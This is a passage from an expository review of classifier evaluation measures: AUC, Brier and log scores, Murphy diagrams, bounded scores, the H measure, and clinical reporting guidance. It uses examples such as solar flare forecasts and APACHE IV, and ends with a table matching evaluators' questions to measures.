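| SIDC (Belgium) | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.515 |
| ASSA (South Korea) | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | infinite |
| MCSTAT (Ireland) | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.587 |

The Irish forecast discriminates about as well as the Belgian one and much better than the Korean one, but its probabilities are so poorly calibrated that it has the worst Brier score of the four. The ROC curves and the Brier scores therefore rank the Irish and Korean forecasts in opposite orders. The split shows that the choice between them depends on whether anyone will recalibrate the forecasts. Perfect recalibration would lower the Irish score to 0.159 but the Korean one only to 0.176, because recalibration can't repair weak discrimination.

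Dimitriadis and colleagues also plot the AUCs of many competing forecasts against their Brier scores. They find that AUC is weakly associated with the whole Brier score and strongly associated with its discrimination part. Their text describes these as solar flare forecasts, but the caption suggests they are forecasts of job training from the Fragile Families Challenge, in which teams used survey data to predict how families would fare. The pattern is expected because neither AUC nor the discrimination part changes under increasing transformations of the forecasts. They conclude that AUC is unsuitable as a measure of overall performance. Even for discrimination alone, they consider the Brier component an attractive alternative. It is in the same units as miscalibration, so one can see whether poor discrimination or miscalibration is the larger problem.

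### The costs inside a proper score

Switching to a proper score still leaves the question of how to weight different costs. Every proper score for a yes-or-no event is, apart from technicalities, a weighted average over c of the loss of a user who trusts the stated probabilities and flags cases with a probability above 1 − c. The Brier score weights every c equally. The log score uses weights proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), which grow without limit as c approaches 0 or 1.

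For a particular decision, much of this weight can fall on irrelevant values of c. Clinicians' thresholds for the ovarian tumour model put c between 0.6 and 0.95, but only 35% of the Brier score's weight lies in that range. The two standard sets of weights for H place a similar share there, with 34% for Beta(2,2) and 36% for the newer weights at that study's prevalence of 49%.

The log score, by contrast, penalizes some errors too heavily if no user considers one kind of error far worse than the other. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with stronger flares (class M1.0), which occurred on 3.5% of 431 days. Of 17 forecasts, the best by the Brier score gave only probabilities of 0 and 1. Its log score was infinite because a flare occurred on a day when it had given a probability of 0. Most of the 17 had worse log scores than a constant forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist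 Reinhard Selten, who objected to treating such an error as unforgivable. How serious the error is depends on the user. An operator for whom a missed flare is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm should act once the probability reaches 0.1%, so a mistaken forecast of zero could do great harm. For an operator who acts at 30%, the difference between 0 and 1% would hardly matter.

Before weights are chosen, a Murphy diagram, which Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend, can show whether the choice matters. It plots the loss from acting on each forecast's stated probabilities against the cost. A cost curve is similar but assumes the best threshold, so the gap between the two curves is the loss due to miscalibration. If one forecast's Murphy curve is lower than another's throughout, that forecast has the better score under every proper scoring rule. The American flare forecast's curve is lower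 than the Korean one's throughout. The Irish and Korean curves cross, so their ranking depends on the weights. The Irish forecast has the lower loss for users who act at probabilities up to about 0.30, for whom a missed flare is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, and the Korean forecast has the lower loss for users who act at probabilities above 0.50.

They also prove that the ROC curves of two calibrated forecasts cross exactly as many times as their Murphy curves do. After recalibration, the curves of A and B cross once in each plot. So if one calibrated classifier's ROC curve is above the other's everywhere, AUC, H and any proper score will rank the two classifiers the same way. The choice of measure matters when the curves cross or the probabilities are inaccurate.

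### Averaging only over plausible conditions

Flores and colleagues propose keeping the average but limiting it to plausible prevalences. The evaluator fixes the costs, asks people who know the setting for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, a and b, and averages performance between them. The average gives equal weight to equal intervals of the log odds of prevalence, because the frequency of a disease can differ by orders of magnitude between populations. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, prevalences below 1 in 1,000 therefore get about half the weight.

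With equal costs, the derivation is short. Let s be a case's stated probability after adjustment to a population with equal numbers of positives and negatives. At a prevalence of π, the user flags the case if s is above 1 − π. A positive case is therefore classified correctly at every prevalence above 1 − s, and a negative one at every prevalence below 1 − s. Let q be s, moved to the nearest limit if it lies outside the range from 1 − b to 1 − a. Integrating over the range gives

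average accuracy = [mean of ln(q/(1 − b)) over positives + mean of ln((1 − q)/a) over negatives] / (width of the range in log odds).

This is a log score in which differences between probabilities count only where they can change a decision, so Flores and colleagues call it a clipped, or bounded, log score. As a approaches 0 and b approaches 1, the penalties become those of the ordinary log score. When one kind of error is worse than the other, the same method averages a version of net benefit instead of accuracy.

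For the probabilities of A and B, two plausible ranges give opposite results:

| Prevalence range | A | B | Flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| 30% to 50% | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the lower range, B does worse than flagging nobody because it gives its highest probability to a negative case. In the higher range, that error matters less and B finds more of the positives. The Brier score ranks A above B, so it would mislead a hospital that expects between 30% and 50% of its patients to have the disease. But the reversal also shows that the choice of limits can change which classifier scores better. Flores and colleagues argue that limits are better than Hand's Beta weights because a doctor can say "between 10% and 30%", whereas few people can say what k should be. H's sensitivity to k supports their argument. However, their score leaves out everything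 outside the limits, so limits that are too narrow can hide a serious weakness.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* applies the same idea to uncertain costs at a fixed prevalence. It derives bounded forms of the Brier score and the log score and includes a software package, briertools, that computes them. The bounded forms answer Assel and colleagues' objection that the Brier score counts costs no clinician holds, because if clinicians act at a risk between 5% and 20%, one can average over that interval only.

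Flores and colleagues illustrate their score with APACHE IV, which uses the condition of intensive care patients to predict whether they will die in hospital. On the public part of the eICU database, accuracy and AUC were both higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but the bounded score was lower. When the groups were compared at the same death rates, performance was lower for African American patients throughout the range, so their higher accuracy came only from a difference in how often patients died. Separating discrimination from miscalibration showed that the model discriminated better among African American patients, as the AUC indicated, but its probabilities for them were badly miscalibrated, which outweighed the better discrimination. For Caucasian patients there was almost no miscalibration.

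The analysis is weak evidence about the fairness of APACHE IV. About 10% of the patients were African American and about 10% of patients died, so the result rests on few deaths, and the whole difference lies within the 95% confidence interval. On the full database, calibration was good, the differences were far smaller, and Flores and colleagues describe the quality of the predictions in the two groups as similar. The example does show that a group can have the higher AUC but the less useful predictions, and that expressing both problems in one unit lets us see which is larger.

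### How often the choice changes the ranking

How often the choice of measure changes the ranking of classifiers depends on how similar the classifiers are, and no study gives a general rate. In *Selecting a Classification Performance Measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) trained a decision tree, a logistic regression, a random forest and a support vector machine on two public data sets and ranked them by ten measures, each of which needs a fixed threshold. The ranking changed radically from one measure to the next. In simulated data, the straight line that best separated the two classes also lay at a quite different angle for each of three measures.

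Reporting several measures does not fully solve the problem. Hand and colleagues point out that the best classifier can differ from measure to measure, and that comparisons across several measures can be circular, with the first classifier beating the second, the second beating the third, and the third beating the first. A weighted sum of the measures avoids this, but it is a new measure whose weights must be justified.

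Averaging over thresholds can reveal a difference between classifiers that a single threshold misses. *Measuring classification performance* (Anagnostopoulos, Hand and Adams, 2024), the manual for the H measure's software, gives an example in which two classifiers predict diabetes in 221 women, 74 of whom had it. Linear discriminant analysis made 49 errors and a nearest-neighbour classifier made 50, but H was 0.48 for the first and 0.37 for the second. The gap was nearly as large with weights centred on equal costs. The two classifiers perform alike around the default threshold, but the first is better at most others. This is a good reason to look beyond one threshold, but not to use H in particular. AUC would very probably have favoured the first classifier too, since its ROC curve lies above the other's over most of its length.

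In *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, Li argues for AUC on different grounds, because it ranked models more consistently across prevalences than the other measures Li tested. The data cover 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 45% of whom were arrested again. By removing people at random from one class and adding people from the other, Li made 156 data sets of the same size with prevalences from about 8% to 83%. On each, Li ranked five kinds of model and a random guesser by AUC and by measures computed after classifying cases at a threshold of 0.5. Across the data sets, the variance of a trained model's rank was 0.11 to 0.42 under AUC, 0.53 to 0.93 under accuracy, and 0.98 to 3.73 under the true positive rate.

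Much of this result follows from the design. Removing or adding cases at random within a class barely changes that class's score distribution, and AUC depends only on the two classes' distributions. The other measures used a threshold of 0.5 even when 8% of the people were positive, where a user would have lowered it. The models then flagged almost nobody, so the true positive rate fell to nearly zero and the rankings became erratic. Li found that averaging the unstable measures over more thresholds made them steadier, which fits this explanation.

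A consistent ranking is not necessarily correct. Ranking the models alphabetically, for example, would give a variance of zero. The best classifier often changes with prevalence, and a useful measure should reflect that. Suppose the two types of error are equally serious and the user sets the best threshold. Classifier A is then better than B at any prevalence below 40%, B is better between 40% and 57%, and they are equal above that. Both have an AUC of 0.75 at every prevalence, so AUC doesn't help the user choose between them. Consistency is a good argument for AUC only when the question is how well a method separates the classes, apart from any use. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a new method still ranks well on a rebalanced data set.

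### What researchers report

The most common practice is still to report error rate or accuracy, which is simpler than any of this. Hand and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of classifier comparisons in which about 97% of the reported results were error rates. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* used Claude 3.5 Haiku to extract the measures from 2,610 papers presented in 2024 at ICML, FAccT and CHIL, a health conference. At ICML and FAccT, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers used accuracy, and AUC was second. At CHIL, AUC was first. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% the log score, even though most of these researchers probably trained their models on the log score or something close to it. The counts depend on how accurately the language model extracted the measures, but the gaps are too wide for modest errors to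 reverse them.

Reporting accuracy alongside AUC can still hide a classifier that misses most positive cases. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of methods for type 2 diabetes, lists a model with an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 85%. Its true positive rate was 11.6%, so it missed almost nine in ten people with diabetes. The other figures imply that about 15% of the people had the disease, so classifying everyone as not having it would have been about as accurate. The problem was the threshold rather than the ranking. With an AUC of 0.82, some threshold must give a true positive rate at least 0.39 higher than the false positive rate, but the difference at the reported threshold was 0.10.

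Verbal grades make the problem worse. *Transparency of reporting and methodological conduct*, a review of prediction models for shoulder replacement, uses a common scale that rates an AUC of 0.90 or more as excellent, 0.80 to 0.89 as good, 0.70 to 0.79 as fair and anything lower as poor. On this scale the ovarian tumour model is excellent, although its net benefit was only slightly higher than that of giving every woman advanced surgery. Classifiers A and B are both fair, although at some costs B is no better than having no classifier. The same AUC can be more than high enough for one decision and too low to be useful for another, so no single scale can be right for all decisions.

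### What the guidance advises

Medical guidance mostly agrees that studies should report AUC alongside other measures. Van Calster and colleagues recommend AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease. The 2024 reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI has led researchers to use similar measures. *Machine Learning to Predict Implant-Based Breast Reconstruction Failure*, which follows the guideline, assesses discrimination with AUC, calibration with plots, and clinical usefulness with decision curves. However, its decision curves cover thresholds from 0 to 100%, most of which no surgeon would consider.

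*From Algorithm to Bedside* offers clinicians seven questions for judging a medical AI tool. The first is which decision the tool would change, and the fifth covers discrimination, calibration and net benefit. This is the right order, because we can't say which errors matter without knowing the decision. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns against relying on accuracy, sensitivity or similar measures at a single threshold, because they don't show how the model ranks patients across the range of risk or whether its probabilities are accurate.

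Other fields give narrower advice. Radiomics uses measurements from medical images to predict, for example, whether a tumour is malignant. For classification, the *Joint EANM/SNMMI guideline on radiomics in nuclear medicine* recommends AUC, sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between the predicted and true classes). None of these measures tests calibration or considers how much harm an error causes, so a model can do well on all five and still lead to poor decisions.

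Hand and colleagues start instead from what the problem requires. They check 26 single-threshold measures against six properties, such as whether a measure takes account of costs, uses all four combinations of decision and truth, and has a real-world meaning. Lacking a property is sometimes an advantage. In a document search, for instance, the vast number of irrelevant documents that the system correctly left out should not improve the score. Only two of the 26 measures take account of costs. One is the weighted F-measure, which combines precision and the true positive rate and ignores correctly classified negatives. The other is the weighted error rate, which is the expected loss at one threshold, with c as the weight. Hand and colleagues leave out AUC, H and the Brier score because the checklist covers only measures of decisions at a given threshold. They say that measures averaging over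 thresholds are useful for choosing a classifier before the threshold is known, but that the resulting order may not hold at the threshold finally adopted.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* sorts measures by whether users decide each case separately or can flag only a fixed number, and by whether they know the threshold when they choose the model. For separate decisions, it recommends net benefit if the threshold is known and the Brier or log score if it is not. For a fixed number of flagged cases, it recommends precision among the top K cases if K is known and AUC if it is not. It considers separate decisions with an uncertain threshold the most common situation in practice, and this is where researchers use the recommended measures least. The scheme is easy to apply, but most users fall between its known and unknown cases. They rarely know the threshold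 exactly, but they also rarely know so little that every cost is equally likely, so the bounded scores suit them.

Some problems need a measure outside this scheme. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the best threshold varies between patients because it depends on how each error affects the patient's welfare. Each point on a ROC curve applies one threshold to everybody, so the evaluator has to apply each patient's own threshold instead and add up the losses. In other problems, the choice of positive class is arbitrary. For example, if the task is to decide which of two linked quantities causes the other, swapping their names swaps the classes. In *LxCIM*, Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) point out that swapping the classes for only some cases can change the AUC, although the problem is the same. They propose a ranking measure that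 these swaps do not affect.

Developers can train classifiers with one measure and compare them with another. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (2026) compared training on a smoothed version of net benefit with the usual training on the log score. Training on net benefit gave the clearest gains for logistic regression and little or no gain for two more flexible methods. A developer can therefore train on the log score, which rewards accurate probabilities across their whole range, and then compare the finished models on the decisions that users will make.

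| What the evaluator wants to know | Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How well the scores rank cases, with no decision in view | AUC, with the ROC curves | Equal areas can hide curves that cross |
| Whether the probabilities are accurate | Brier or log score split into its parts, with a calibration plot | The total includes costs that no user has |
| Which classifier is best at known costs and prevalence | Expected loss or net benefit | The result may not hold elsewhere |
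| Which is best when costs or prevalence lie in a known range | Decision curve or bounded score | The result depends on the limits |
| Which is best when the costs are unknown | Cost curves or a Murphy diagram; H with stated weights if one number is necessary | The weights may not match any user |
| Which finds the most positives among a fixed number of cases | Precision among the top K | The order can change with K or with the number of cases |
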